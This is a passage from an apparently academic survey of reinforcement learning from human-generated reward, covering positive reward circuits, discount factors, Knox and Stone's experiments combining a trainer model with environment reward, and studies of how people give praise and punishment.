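Even a mostly negative trainer was not safe. Half of those who gave more criticism than praise still created a positive circuit. The seven trainers who avoided one all gave less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of criticism. (Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, an earlier conference paper, say that 66.7% of the trainers created circuits, not 35 of 42, but in the later article 66.7% is the share who gave mostly positive reward.)

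Whether a circuit forms depends on which steps the trainer praises. A trainer who gives little praise overall can still create one by praising steps that the agent can repeat, so a positive bias is not the whole explanation.

### Why early systems were short-sighted

When a program supplies the reward, designers rarely set the discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone noticed that designers of agents that learned from people had chosen much lower values, a pattern nobody had pointed out. The kitchen robot used 0.75 and TAMER used 0. Cobot, an agent that Charles Isbell and colleagues placed in a text-based online community, used 0.7. Three other systems used 0.75 or 0.9. At 0.75, a reward ten steps away counts for less than 6% of its full value.

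The one apparent exception, a controller for an artificial arm, used a discount factor of 0.99. But it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so it discounted a reward one second away to about 13% of its value. Discount factors are hard to compare without knowing the length of a step.

Heavy discounting keeps an agent out of positive circuits, which is a good reason for these choices even if the designers didn't know it. But the trainer has to teach the agent every step, because a myopic agent learns which actions the trainer likes but not where those actions lead.

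Knox and Stone looked for a way to have the agent still take future reward into account. In the maze, reaching the water ended the episode, so the agent could earn no more praise. They made it a continuing task, in which an agent that reached the water returned to the start and could keep earning reward. In the corridor, an agent that finishes repeatedly would earn the trainer's +1 on every step, for a discounted total of 20 at γ = 0.95, compared with 4.6 for walking back and forth.

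Suppose a trainer's general encouragement adds a constant amount c to every reward. In a continuing task with γ below 1, this adds c / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their order stays the same. The encouragement is therefore harmless, provided that the agent finds the best policy. In an episodic task, it adds more to the return of a policy that takes longer to finish.

The results fit this argument. With 107 trainers in the continuing maze, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of far-sighted learning from live human reward. Success was lower at a discount factor of 1, as expected, because an endless sum of rewards gives the agent no sensible way to compare policies.

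Far-sighted agents also learned more than a route. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the water five times during training and started them from each of ten cells off the best path. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the water from all ten. The researchers then blocked the usual path just before the water. Nine of the 19 agents found a way round, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at lower values. The agents at γ = 0.99 may have done better in the first test partly because they had visited more of the maze during training. The blocked-path test is better evidence that they had learned where the goal was, though about half of them failed it.

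The agents in these experiments received no environment reward, and a designer who wants to add one has to check that it still works after the change to a continuing task. Suppose the environment reward is −1 for every step, including the last. This favours the shortest path in an episodic task, because the penalties stop at the goal. In a continuing task they never stop, so every policy has the same return and the agent learns nothing from the environment reward.

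### Where the problem returned

The frog's program could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. This is impossible in a large task, where most algorithms mainly update the values of states near the agent. Knox and Stone tested such an algorithm in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99. The median agent took 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 when the program updated every cell.

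Their explanation is that all values start at zero and most reward is positive, so the places the agent has visited soon have higher values than those it hasn't. The agent stays near them, so it keeps updating their values and the trainer never gets to reward anything near the water. Starting with high values everywhere would encourage exploration, but the agent would appear to ignore its trainer for a long time.

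Results were similar in Mountain Car. Knox and Stone reused the 19 reward models, whose trainers had taught myopic agents, and made the task continuing. At γ = 0.99, this change shortened episodes by about 153 steps. But performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

In the last of the six experiments, the maze also contained a pit, which was closer to the start than the water was. In the original episodic maze, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because the agent would head for the water to end the punishment. With the pit added, the agent could end the punishment sooner by entering the pit, which counted as failure. Among the 59 trainers, those with a continuing task and an agent that updated every cell did best, as before. In the episodic version, the agent that updated only nearby cells succeeded more often than the one that updated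 all of them, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits.

When an agent's objective is wrong, optimising it better can make the agent learn less well from its trainer. In 2014, Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for applications at the time and continuing tasks for research. That advice rests on two small tasks. It is also little help when environment reward comes late, because a myopic agent would ignore that reward.

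### Rewards as messages

Mark Ho and his colleagues studied whether people who give rewards think of them as incentives for the learner to collect or as messages that an action was right or wrong. The two interpretations lead to the same behaviour if the learner has only one choice to make, but they differ when it can walk in a loop. A trainer offering incentives should avoid rewarding loops, because the learner could repeat them to collect more reward. This isn't a concern for a trainer sending messages.

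The experiments used a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog had to reach the house by moving up twice and then right twice, without entering the four garden tiles. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported the first experiment, in which 39 people judged every possible move once. A different dog made each move, so nobody could respond to a dog's earlier moves. The scale ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

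In one case, the dog walks a loop of six steps, following the path for three steps, then turning down through the garden and returning to the start. A trainer who marks each move right or wrong would praise four of these steps and scold two. Of the 39 people, 36 gave the loop a positive total reward, and the average total was +1.20. For a learner that simply maximizes these rewards with γ = 0.99, looping forever would be worth about 20. With β = 1, adding an environment reward of 1 or even 10 for entering the house would not be enough to make it stop looping.

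In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a later and fuller account of the same experiment, Ho, Cushman and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 participants believed a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The average judgment over all moves was −0.03, so these trainers had no positive bias. They created loops by praising right moves and punishing wrong ones about equally.

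The experiment may have confused people by putting shocks and treats, which are naturally incentives, on the same scale as scolding and praise, which are naturally messages. Ho and his colleagues repeated it with 80 people, half of whom used only physical rewards and punishments and half only words. A positive loop appeared in the responses of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

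The message interpretation fits some trainers better than others. About 15 of the original 39 trainers marked moves right or wrong as expected. Another 16 rewarded the dog whenever it was on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Few of them had misunderstood the task, since only five failed to mention the house when asked to describe the task. Perhaps they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. This is a problem for a method such as Advise, which assumes that every label is equally likely to be correct. A trainer who always praises a backward step repeats the same error, so more labels would only make the agent more confident that the step is right.

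### Do trainers adapt?

All these judgments concerned separate moves, so a trainer had no chance to see a dog exploit the rewards. In three further experiments with 180 people each, Ho and his colleagues let participants train learning programs over ten "game days". Four of the six programs maximised reward. The other two treated it as evidence about which policy the trainer had in mind, using the rule

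P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

where π is a possible target policy and each f is the trainer's response to action a in state s. The program starts with a probability for every policy, 2,592 of them in one version. Each time the trainer responds, it raises the probability of the policies that would make such a response likely. Praise for a step that the program already knows to be right tells it almost nothing new, so it has no motive to go back and earn the praise again.

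The trainers got all six programs to stay on the path, but only those who taught the two inferring programs could reliably get their learner into the house. The programs that maximised reward often walked back and forth to collect more praise. This happened whether or not the dog sometimes moved at random, and again when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet.

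Programs that maximised reward could learn the task. Simulated trainers succeeded with all six by rewarding only entry to the house and punishing steps backward or into the garden. Human trainers rarely found this solution. Ho and his colleagues compared the rewards people gave for the same correct moves and found no sign that people had given less to programs that were exploiting their rewards. In the first of the three experiments, people even gave slightly larger rewards to the programs best at exploiting them.

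This is compatible with the frog experiment, where trainers of far-sighted agents gave more negative reward, because the two findings measure different things. Knox and Stone compared total praise with total criticism. An agent that wanders off gives its trainer more to criticise, so the balance can shift even if the trainer responds to each kind of move in the same way. The trainer who discovered that only punishment worked shows that some people adapt deliberately, but the dog experiments suggest that they are a minority, at least during a short session.

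More practice or better instructions might change this. The sessions were short, and nobody told the participants that some of the learners were adding up rewards. People also expect a dog or a child to understand praise. They might behave differently if they knew they were rewarding a reward-maximising program, though Ho and his colleagues point out that even experts in reinforcement learning often create positive loops by mistake.

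### Praise that fades

The same trainer may also reward the same action differently from one week to the next. Isbell and his colleagues saw this with Cobot, which learned from the reactions of chat-room users over several months. The reward it collected fell over time, but they did not conclude that users liked it less. People tend to stop rewarding behaviour they have come to expect, so a falling total can mean either that the agent is failing or that it has succeeded.

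Ho and his colleagues could separate these cases because they controlled what the learner did. They showed 37 people a dog whose improvement they had programmed. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop. The loop earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave it a positive total. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop, and their average was +0.19, which is not significantly different from zero. Their rewards for the correct steps along the path had fallen from almost 0.9 near the start to about 0.4.

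Fading praise can remove a positive loop, but only after the learner has behaved well for some time. A learner that maximises reward may never behave well for that long, because it starts looping while the praise is still high.

In the 2017 paper that introduced COACH, James MacGlashan and colleagues tested more directly whether feedback depends on what the learner usually does. Their participants also trained a virtual dog, and all of them eventually saw it behave in the same mediocre way. Before that, some had seen the dog behave worse and others had seen it behave better. People judged the final behaviour more favourably when it was an improvement, as the advantage interpretation predicts.

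If people gave exact advantages, adding their reward to the environment reward would be safe. Let V(s) be the return the learner can expect from state s if it keeps to its current policy. The advantage of an action is then, on average,

H = R + γV(s′) − V(s).

The last two terms are a potential-based bonus with V as the potential. The sum R + βH is therefore (1 + β)R plus β times that bonus, and has the same optimal policies as R alone. This holds only if the trainer judges by the same environment reward and discount factor as the agent, and if V stays fixed or the program records each potential as it changes.

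Real feedback only partly fits this formula. Once a learner behaves perfectly, the advantage of every correct step is zero, yet the trainers who had watched seven perfect days still gave about 0.4 for each one. An exact advantage also requires the trainer to know how good the learner's current policy is. People were better at this than one might expect. Among the 37 trainers in the shorter experiment, estimates of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their estimates of how much it had improved since the previous day were much less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.44. (The 2015 paper gives 0.85 for improvement in what appears to be the same experiment, so this second figure is less certain.)

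The effect of fading praise depends on how a program handles silence. The Mountain Car models ignored silence, so earlier praise kept its effect. The frog's program updated its model at every step and counted silence as zero. If a satisfied trainer stopped pressing the button, the program would gradually unlearn the praise. If an agent added its prediction of the trainer's reward to the environment reward, the value of a correct action would then fall, although neither the task nor the trainer's opinion had changed.

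## Experiments that compare eight ways of combining the signals

If a trainer's praise changes while the agent is learning, it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the trainer or from the method of combining the signals. In 2010, Knox and Stone avoided this problem with sequential TAMER+RL. After a trainer finished teaching an ordinary TAMER agent, the researchers froze Ĥ and gave it to a new agent that learned from environment reward, so one recorded training session could supply the same Ĥ for any number of runs.

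The new agent used SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that applies each correction to several recent steps. The number λ sets how quickly the correction weakens with each step back in time. For the robot vacuum cleaner, the reward for reaching the dock would raise the value of the nursery door on the first trip.

The experiments measured success only by environment reward. To succeed, a combination had to beat both SARSA(λ) alone and a TAMER agent that used Ĥ alone, either in cumulative reward over the whole run or in final performance.

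### Eight uses for a frozen model

In the table, c is a constant and β is a weight that the program multiplies by 0.98 after every episode, except in Q augmentation, where β stays constant.

| Method | Rule | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learn from R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) | Approval is extra reward |
| Extra feature | Add Ĥ(s, a) to the features from which the agent estimates Q(s, a) | The agent can learn how much approval matters |
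| Initial values | Before learning starts, fit Q(s, a) to cĤ(s, a) | Approval is a first guess at the return |
| Q augmentation | Use Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) for choosing and for updating | Approval is a lasting addition to the estimated return |
| Extra action | Add the action argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a) to the available actions, with its own starting value | The agent can learn when to do what the trainer would approve |
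| Action biasing | Take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), but update Q as usual | Approval steers behaviour without altering the values |
| Control sharing | With probability β, take the action with the highest Ĥ; otherwise let the learner choose | The agent learns from something like demonstrations |
| State potential | Learn from R(s, a) + c[φ(sₜ) − φ(sₜ₋₁)], where φ(s) = maxₐ Ĥ(s, a) | States that offer a well-approved action are worth reaching |

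Knox and Stone wanted methods that a designer could add to almost any value-based learner. They therefore tuned SARSA(λ) on its own and used the same settings for all eight combinations. They also wanted the influence of Ĥ to fade so that the optimal policies stayed the same, though Q augmentation preserves those policies even without fading.

### Mountain car

The first test was Mountain Car, with an environment reward of −1 for every step before the car reaches the top. Knox and Stone chose two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task, one whose model was typical, near the middle of the 19 by environment reward, and one whose model was the best. They then ran each combination at least 30 times, for 500 episodes each time. For methods with an adjustable weight or constant, they tried four to six powers of ten and reported the one with the highest cumulative reward.

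Action biasing earned the most reward over the 500 episodes with both models, and control sharing came second. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also beat SARSA(λ) alone. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward than the TAMER agent. This comparison was demanding because the TAMER agent already had a good policy in its first episode.

The other four methods were disappointing. Starting from initial values based on Ĥ helped a little, and the state potential had hardly any effect. The extra action helped with the best model but did much worse than SARSA(λ) with the typical one. Agents with the extra feature consistently did worse than agents with no human help.

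The gains included better final performance as well as faster learning. Most of the combinations performed better than SARSA(λ) in the last 100 episodes, so Knox and Stone trained SARSA(λ) for another 500. It then averaged −102.8 or −98.8 per episode, depending on its starting values. Almost all the combinations that had been ahead after 500 episodes were still ahead of these figures, so guidance had led those agents to policies that SARSA(λ) had not found in twice as many episodes.

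Knox and Stone suggest two reasons why some methods failed. The extra feature's weight affects the estimate for every state and action, so correcting one estimate changes all the others. This feature, the initial values and the extra action also change the learner's value model at the start, and settings tuned for the old model may not suit the new one. If so, some of these methods might do better after retuning.

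The state potential discards most of what the trainer knows. If the trainer gives +1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one in every state, the highest Ĥ is +1 everywhere, so the potential never changes and the bonus is always zero. Knox and Stone take the weak result as a sign that human reward mainly reflects how actions compare within a state. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about the value of states.

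### When good advice makes an action look bad

These rankings depend on the values the agent starts with. Knox and Stone tested optimistic values of 0 and pessimistic values of about −120, which is roughly the worst return a good policy gets from any state. SARSA(λ) alone did best with optimistic values, but nearly every combination did better with pessimistic ones. With optimistic values, only reward shaping consistently improved final performance.

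This happens because every step gives a reward of −1, so an optimistic value can only fall. Suppose an agent uses action biasing with a starting β of 100, and Ĥ is +1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one. The agent keeps taking the right action and learns that its return is −90. The wrong action, which it has not tried, still has a value of 0. The totals are now −90 + 100 = 10 and 0 − 100 = −100, so the agent keeps following the advice. After 40 episodes, however, β drops below 45 and the wrong action has the higher total. The agent then has to try the actions the trainer warned against to find out that they are bad.

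If both values start at −120, experience raises the value of the right action to −90 while the other action's value stays at −120. The right action then has the higher total no matter how small β becomes.

Pessimistic initial values have two drawbacks. First, the designer needs to know roughly what return a good policy achieves, which may not be known in a new task. Second, they can keep the agent following mediocre advice. If the advised action returns −110 and an untried alternative would return −90, the alternative still starts at −120 and looks worse. Even after β has faded to zero, the agent would try the alternative only through random exploration, because its values still reflect where the trainer led it.

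### A second task and a range of weights

In 2012, Knox and Stone retested the four successful methods under a stricter standard, which required a method to beat both SARSA(λ) and the TAMER agent in both cumulative reward and final performance to count as a full success. They repeated the Mountain Car experiments using the original training records and added cart pole, where the environment reward is +1 for each step the pole stays near vertical. One of the two researchers trained the only Ĥ for cart pole. Runs lasted 500 episodes on Mountain Car and 150 on cart pole.

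| Method | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Met all four criteria | Met all four criteria |
| Control sharing | Met all four criteria | Met all four criteria |
| Q augmentation | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures and the TAMER agent in final performance | Met all four criteria, but performed significantly worse than the two methods above |
| Reward shaping | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures and the TAMER agent in final performance | No significant difference from SARSA(λ), even at the best β tested |

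Knox and Stone do not give a separate explanation for the null result on cart pole. General approval may add nothing to a task that already rewards every step. If the trainer's reward averages 0.5 per step and β is 1, the agent receives about 1.5 for each balanced step instead of 1, and its ranking of policies hardly changes. It can learn something new only from the differences between approved and disapproved pushes.

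The results in the table use the best β for each method, which a designer would not know in advance. Knox and Stone therefore also compared the methods across a range of β values, looking at how badly each did at its worst β, how wide a range of values helped, and whether any single value worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

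In Mountain Car, the largest weight that had worked in the sequential setting was 100 for action biasing but only 10 for reward shaping (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*). Positive circuits, loops that earn the agent net positive reward, are a likely reason for the lower limit. At a weight of 10, a step with a predicted human reward of +1 gives the agent a total reward of 9 instead of −1. The total stays positive until β falls below 1, which takes 114 episodes. Reward shaping still worked with this weight, which suggests that the agents seldom found positive circuits before β had faded.

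### Guiding the choice or changing the values

Knox and Stone conclude from the ranking that "the more a technique directly affects action selection, the better it does", and that a method does worse the more it alters the value update. An added reward influences exploration only indirectly, by changing the values, although they note that people usually justify reward shaping as a guide to exploration. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from the resulting experience. Q augmentation guides exploration directly but also alters the value update, and its results fall in between.

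The robot vacuum cleaner example shows how the methods differ when the two signals disagree. As before, the correct values are 8 for the nursery door and 6.2 for the kitchen door, and the owner's Ĥ is −1 for the nursery door and +1 for the moves into the kitchen and the hallway. β starts at 1 and falls by 2% after each trip. For reward shaping, we assume for now that the robot's values always match the current β.

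| Trips completed | β | Reward shaping: nursery, kitchen | Action biasing: nursery, kitchen | Control sharing: chance of kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.00, **8.10** | 7.00, **7.20** | 100% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 7.18, **7.75** | **7.18**, 7.02 | 82% |
| 30 | 0.55 | **7.45**, 7.24 | **7.45**, 6.75 | 55% |
| 50 | 0.36 | **7.64**, 6.89 | **7.64**, 6.56 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.13 | **7.87**, 6.45 | **7.87**, 6.33 | 13% |

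The robot returns to the nursery route after six trips with action biasing, as before, but after 24 with reward shaping, which also counts the later praise.

In practice, reward shaping takes even longer. A learner updates only the values of actions it takes, so while the robot uses the kitchen route, the value of the nursery door stays at 7, which it learned when β was 1. That value still includes the old disapproval, and lowering β doesn't remove it. The value of the kitchen door falls below 7 only after 43 trips, or later if the robot updates it slowly. With action biasing, the stored values stay at 8 and 6.2, so a change in β takes effect at once.

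Control sharing has no such turning point. The robot takes the kitchen route less and less often, and after 35 trips it takes it less than half the time. The size of the conflict makes no difference: if the nursery route were worth 800, the robot would still go through the kitchen 55% of the time after 30 trips, whereas a robot with action biasing would ignore the advice from the start. β is therefore easier to set for control sharing, since it is a probability and does not depend on the scale of the environment reward, but the agent also follows bad advice just as often when a lot is at stake.

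With all three methods, the robot eventually goes through the nursery again, but the owner's advice influences it longest with reward shaping, which is an advantage if a child is asleep there.

### How far ahead to count approval

Knox and colleagues offer another explanation for why action biasing does better. The values that an agent learns under reward shaping are the sum of two parts (leaving out the weight):

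Q(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) + Q_Ĥ(s, a).

Q_R is the expected return in environment reward, and Q_Ĥ is the expected return in predicted human reward. In reward shaping, both returns have the same discount factor. If the discount factor for human reward is 0, Q_Ĥ(s, a) is Ĥ(s, a), and choosing the action with the highest sum is action biasing. The two methods are therefore the ends of a range of discount factors for human reward, and a designer could choose any value in between.

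In this account, a method's success depends on how far ahead the agent adds up approval, whereas in the 2012 account it depends on whether approval affects the choice of action or the learning update. The comparison of eight methods cannot decide between these explanations, because the successful methods that leave the update unchanged also count only immediate approval. Testing PIES with a trainer's Ĥ would distinguish them, because a PIES agent adds up future advice but uses the total only when choosing actions. PIES should do well if the 2012 account is right, but it should run into the same trouble as reward shaping if the discounting matters.

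Later researchers have largely adopted the practical advice. Najar and Chetouani conclude that policy shaping, in which they include methods that act on the choice of action, performs better overall. One of the three studies they cite for this is the 2012 experiment, so their conclusion is only partly independent support. They add that these methods, unlike Q augmentation, also suit learners that have no value function. According to Bahrpeyma, the main theoretical contribution of this line of research is the recognition that human feedback is not an environment reward. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a system that also uses human feedback to choose actions and the environment reward to learn. It asks people only about the actions the agent is least certain of, and merges their answers with the agent's policy when it acts.

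### How well the conclusion holds up

The ranking is based on three human reward models, two for Mountain Car and one for cart pole. The repeated runs show that the differences between methods are not due to chance in the agent's learning. But every run with a given model reuses the same person's feedback, so forty runs provide no more information about differences between trainers than one run does. The cart-pole trainer also helped design the methods, and an ordinary user might produce a less useful Ĥ.

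The training may also have favoured the winning methods. All the Ĥ models came from people teaching myopic agents. Action biasing and control sharing use Ĥ in the same myopic way, but reward shaping adds it up over many steps, which the trainers had no reason to allow for.

Other choices affect the comparison with SARSA(λ). The combinations benefited from having their best β picked afterwards, and from sequential results that leave out the episodes in which the person taught the TAMER agent. In cart pole, Knox and Stone chose settings for SARSA(λ) that gave up some performance for stability, partly because a very good agent would balance the pole for too long to finish a run. In Mountain Car, however, they used the best settings found for SARSA(λ) alone, which put the combinations at a disadvantage. These choices make the size of the gains uncertain, but they matter less for the ranking of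 the combinations, which all had the same learner and the same Ĥ.

Q augmentation's middle ranking is harder to interpret because, in the 2012 experiments, β stayed constant in this method but faded in the other three. Its results might therefore reflect the constant weight as well as the method's effect on the value update. The 2010 experiment has a similar but larger problem, because none of the four worst methods had a fading weight. Knox and Stone note that a gentle influence that recedes smoothly was associated with good performance.

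Knox's dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, states that two techniques "consistently outperform" learning from either signal alone. That is accurate for Mountain Car and cart pole, but both are small control tasks with few variables and actions. Knox and Stone mention one extension by Sridharan, who found that action biasing also helped in a simulated soccer task where three players keep the ball from two opponents. Sridharan's program increased β as the learner's policy and Ĥ agreed more often. Such a rule gives the trainer the least influence when the two signals conflict. This protects the agent from a confused trainer, but it also limits the influence of a trainer who has noticed a fault in the environment reward.

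The earlier experiments all used SARSA(λ), and none had a trainer who was wrong on purpose. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) included such a trainer and tested the same four methods with Q-learning, which differs from SARSA in that each update assumes the agent will take the best-looking action next. The tasks were cart pole and a small version of Pac-Man. The trainer indicated the best action while the agent learned, instead of training an Ĥ beforehand. The program gave that action a positive score and every other action an equally large negative one.

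Ten volunteers each trained the agents five times. In Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing again did better than the other two methods. In cart pole, all four were only slightly better than Q-learning alone. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging a task that changes continuously.

The ranking changed when a simulated trainer made many mistakes. In cart pole, the agent can only push left or right, so a trainer who is correct half the time does no better than guessing. With such a trainer, all four methods performed poorly and control sharing did not converge. When the trainer was correct 51% of the time, reward shaping did slightly better than Q-learning alone. Yu and colleagues report that action biasing and control sharing did far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation when the advice was error-prone.

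Averaging explains much of this reversal. With scores of +10 and −10, a trainer who is correct 51% of the time gives the better push an average score of 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2, and the worse push −0.2. A reward-shaping agent averages the scores over many visits, so the slight majority of correct scores gradually has an effect. An action-biasing agent instead uses each score immediately. At full weight, the latest score determines the action whenever the two values differ by less than 20, and that score is wrong 49% of the time.

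A frozen Ĥ would remove some of this disadvantage, because the regression that produces Ĥ averages the trainer's errors before the agent acts on them, although averaging cannot remove a mistake that the trainer makes every time. The reversal is therefore stronger evidence about raw feedback than about sequential TAMER+RL.

Even the new ranking depended on the weight. When Yu and colleagues raised the scores to +100 and −100, just a few errors made reward shaping and Q augmentation perform much worse. A single wrong score can outweigh the reward from many steps of cart pole, which gives 1 per step, and the agent has to return to the same situation many times before its values recover.

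## Experiments with a person giving feedback while the agent learns

In sequential TAMER+RL, nobody can correct a mistake that appears after the trainer has finished. A trainer who gives feedback while the agent learns can correct such mistakes, but the agent then has to respond visibly to that feedback without discarding what it has learned from environment reward.

Knox and Stone also want the agent to behave steadily, because a person cannot easily judge behaviour that keeps changing. Control sharing makes this difficult. When β is 0.5, the agent switches at random between its own policy and the trainer's, so the trainer may see good and bad moves within the same second.

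### A separate weight for each situation

Their 2012 solution makes β depend on where the person has recently trained the agent, so the agent can follow the trainer in one situation and keep its own policy in another.

The program describes each situation by a list of features, f, with values between 0 and 1. In Mountain Car, a feature stands for one combination of position and speed, and its value rises as the car gets closer to that combination. For every feature, the program also keeps a trace, e, which records how recently the person trained the agent while that feature was active. At every step of a training session, the program raises each trace by the rule

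eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2 fᵢ).

When nobody is training, it multiplies all the traces by a decay factor just below 1 at every step. The weight is then

β = c (e·f) / ‖f‖₁

where e·f is the sum of the traces, each multiplied by its feature, and ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features. The fraction is an average of the traces in which the most active features count most. The constant c is the highest value β can reach.

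For action biasing in Mountain Car, Knox and Stone set c to 100. Suppose a trainer has just taught the car how to leave the bottom of the valley. When the car returns there, the fraction might be 0.9, which makes β 90. Far up the hill, where few of the same features are active, it might be 0.05, which makes β 5. If Ĥ is +1 for one action and −1 for another, the bias shifts the difference between their totals by 180 in the valley but only 10 on the hill. Typical returns in this task are around −100, so a shift of 180 outweighs almost anything the agent has learned, while a shift of 10 changes its choice only when the two actions are nearly equal.

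Once the trainer stops, both weights shrink. In an earlier (2011) version of the method, Knox and colleagues used a decay factor of 0.9998, which reduces the traces to a tenth after about 11,500 steps, or roughly 100 episodes. The weights of 90 and 5 would then be 9 and 0.5. After another 100 episodes they would be 0.9 and 0.05, and the environment reward would determine nearly every choice.

The weight rises much faster than it falls. A fully active feature's trace goes from 0 to 1 in five steps, or less than a second in Mountain Car. The trainer therefore takes over almost at once in the situation being trained, and the agent keeps its earlier policy mainly in other situations.

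One weakness is that the traces fade with time even if the agent has had no chance to use the advice, so advice about a rarely visited situation may expire before the agent returns to it. The 2012 version also raises the traces throughout a training session, even when the trainer is silent. This increases the influence of Ĥ, although the trainer may be silent because they approve of what the agent learned from the environment.

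Live training can temporarily correct a faulty environment reward, as in the robot vacuum cleaner example. Suppose c is 1 and the owner has fully trained the robot to leave the bedroom by the kitchen door. As before, the robot prefers the kitchen only while β is above 0.9. With a decay factor of 0.9998, β falls to 0.9 after about 530 steps, or 176 trips by the three-step kitchen route, and then the robot goes back through the nursery. If the owner sees this, one more correction restores the full weight, but the weight decays again, so somebody has to keep checking that the robot doesn't disturb the sleeping child.

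### Tests with expert trainers

Knox and Stone tested the method with action biasing and control sharing, the two techniques that did best in the sequential experiments. One of the two researchers did all the training, starting either in the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 episodes of Mountain Car or 25 of cart pole. Each session lasted about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole. Because each run needed its own live session, they could do only three runs per condition, or 24 in all.

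Both methods earned more reward than SARSA(λ) on both tasks. Control sharing on cart pole with the later start came closest to SARSA(λ), and its agents still received almost twice as much reward. The pattern is clear, but with three runs per condition it is not statistically significant.

Agents earned more over the whole run when training began with the first episode, so a trainer who arrives late might do better to make the agent start again from nothing. To test this, Knox and Stone compared stretches of equal length, each beginning with the first episode of training. The agents that had already learned alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although they had received fewer episodes of training. Knox and Stone call this result conclusive, but that is too strong because there were so few runs and the trainer knew the algorithm and the condition.

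The 2011 test by Knox and colleagues was smaller in scope but had far more data. Two of the three researchers trained Mountain Car agents in 120 sessions of ten episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes. Agents with action biasing performed significantly better than SARSA(λ) at all three starting points, both over the full 500 episodes and over the last 100. (For cumulative reward with the latest start, the advantage over the stronger version of SARSA(λ) becomes doubtful once one corrects for a difference in starting positions.)

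Reward shaping did worse. The agents improved while the person was training them, but their performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the person stopped and took about another 100 episodes to recover. Knox and colleagues attribute this to the learning update, which bases the value of each step on the value of the next, so predicted approval keeps spreading to earlier steps after the trainer has left.

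The size of the weight supports this explanation. Reward shaping used a weight c of 10, so a praised step in a fully trained situation earned the agent a net reward of 9, as in the sequential experiments. This net reward stays positive for about 11,500 steps after training ends, so the agent has plenty of time to learn that driving around on the hillside is worth more than reaching the top.

Action biasing also worked with flawed models of the trainer. Some sessions produced an Ĥ that would have trapped a pure TAMER agent in an endless loop from certain starting positions. With these models, action biasing earned an average reward per episode of between −99 and −103, compared with −98 to −104 for models without this fault. The environment reward breaks such loops because each lap lowers the values of the actions in the loop.

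### Trusting the trainer who agrees

The trace measures when a person gave advice, but not how good the advice was. *Bootstrap Learning and Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robust Performance in Agent Domains* (Sridharan and Aerolla, 2011) gives a formula for the agreement-based weight that Sridharan used in simulated soccer.

The agent first learns alone, and the program keeps the N policies that perform best. When a person starts giving feedback, the program builds a separate policy from it and counts how often this policy makes the same choice as each of the others. The human weight is

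w = Σ pmᵢ mᵢ / Σ pmᵢ

where pmᵢ is the performance of policy i and mᵢ is how well it matches the person's policy. Suppose the two best Tetris policies clear 200 and 100 lines, and the person's policy agrees with them on 80% and 50% of moves. The weight is then (200 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5) / 300 = 0.7.

Four people with little experience of the tasks gave feedback about twice per game in Tetris and at most twice per episode in simulated soccer. In soccer, they deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten. The combined agents did significantly better than learners without human feedback on both tasks. In Tetris, they also cleared more lines than agents that gave human feedback less weight after every episode.

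This last comparison doesn't show that agreement was the reason. The Tetris runs lasted 5,000 episodes, and a weight that shrinks after every episode may be close to zero for most of a run that long. A constant weight would have been a better control, because it would also have kept the later feedback useful.

A correct trainer who disagrees with the agent loses influence, and how much depends on how many of the agent's choices the program compares with the trainer's feedback. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has settled on the nursery route, which requires one choice in the bedroom and one in the nursery. The owner disagrees with the first but accepts the second, because a robot already in the nursery should leave for the dock. The match is 0.5, so the weight is also 0.5, and with action biasing the totals are 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 for the nursery door and 6.2 + 0.5 = 6.7 for the kitchen door. The robot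 goes through the nursery and wakes the child, although at a weight of 1 it would have gone through the kitchen.

The result changes if the program measures agreement over more of the robot's work. Suppose the robot makes 20 choices a day and the owner objects to only one. The match is then 0.95, and the totals are 7.05 and 7.15, so the robot goes through the kitchen. Under this rule, a single objection can change the agent's choice if it comes from someone who otherwise agrees with the agent, but the rule suppresses feedback from a trainer who thinks the agent is wrong about most things.

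### Speaking, and steering at the same time

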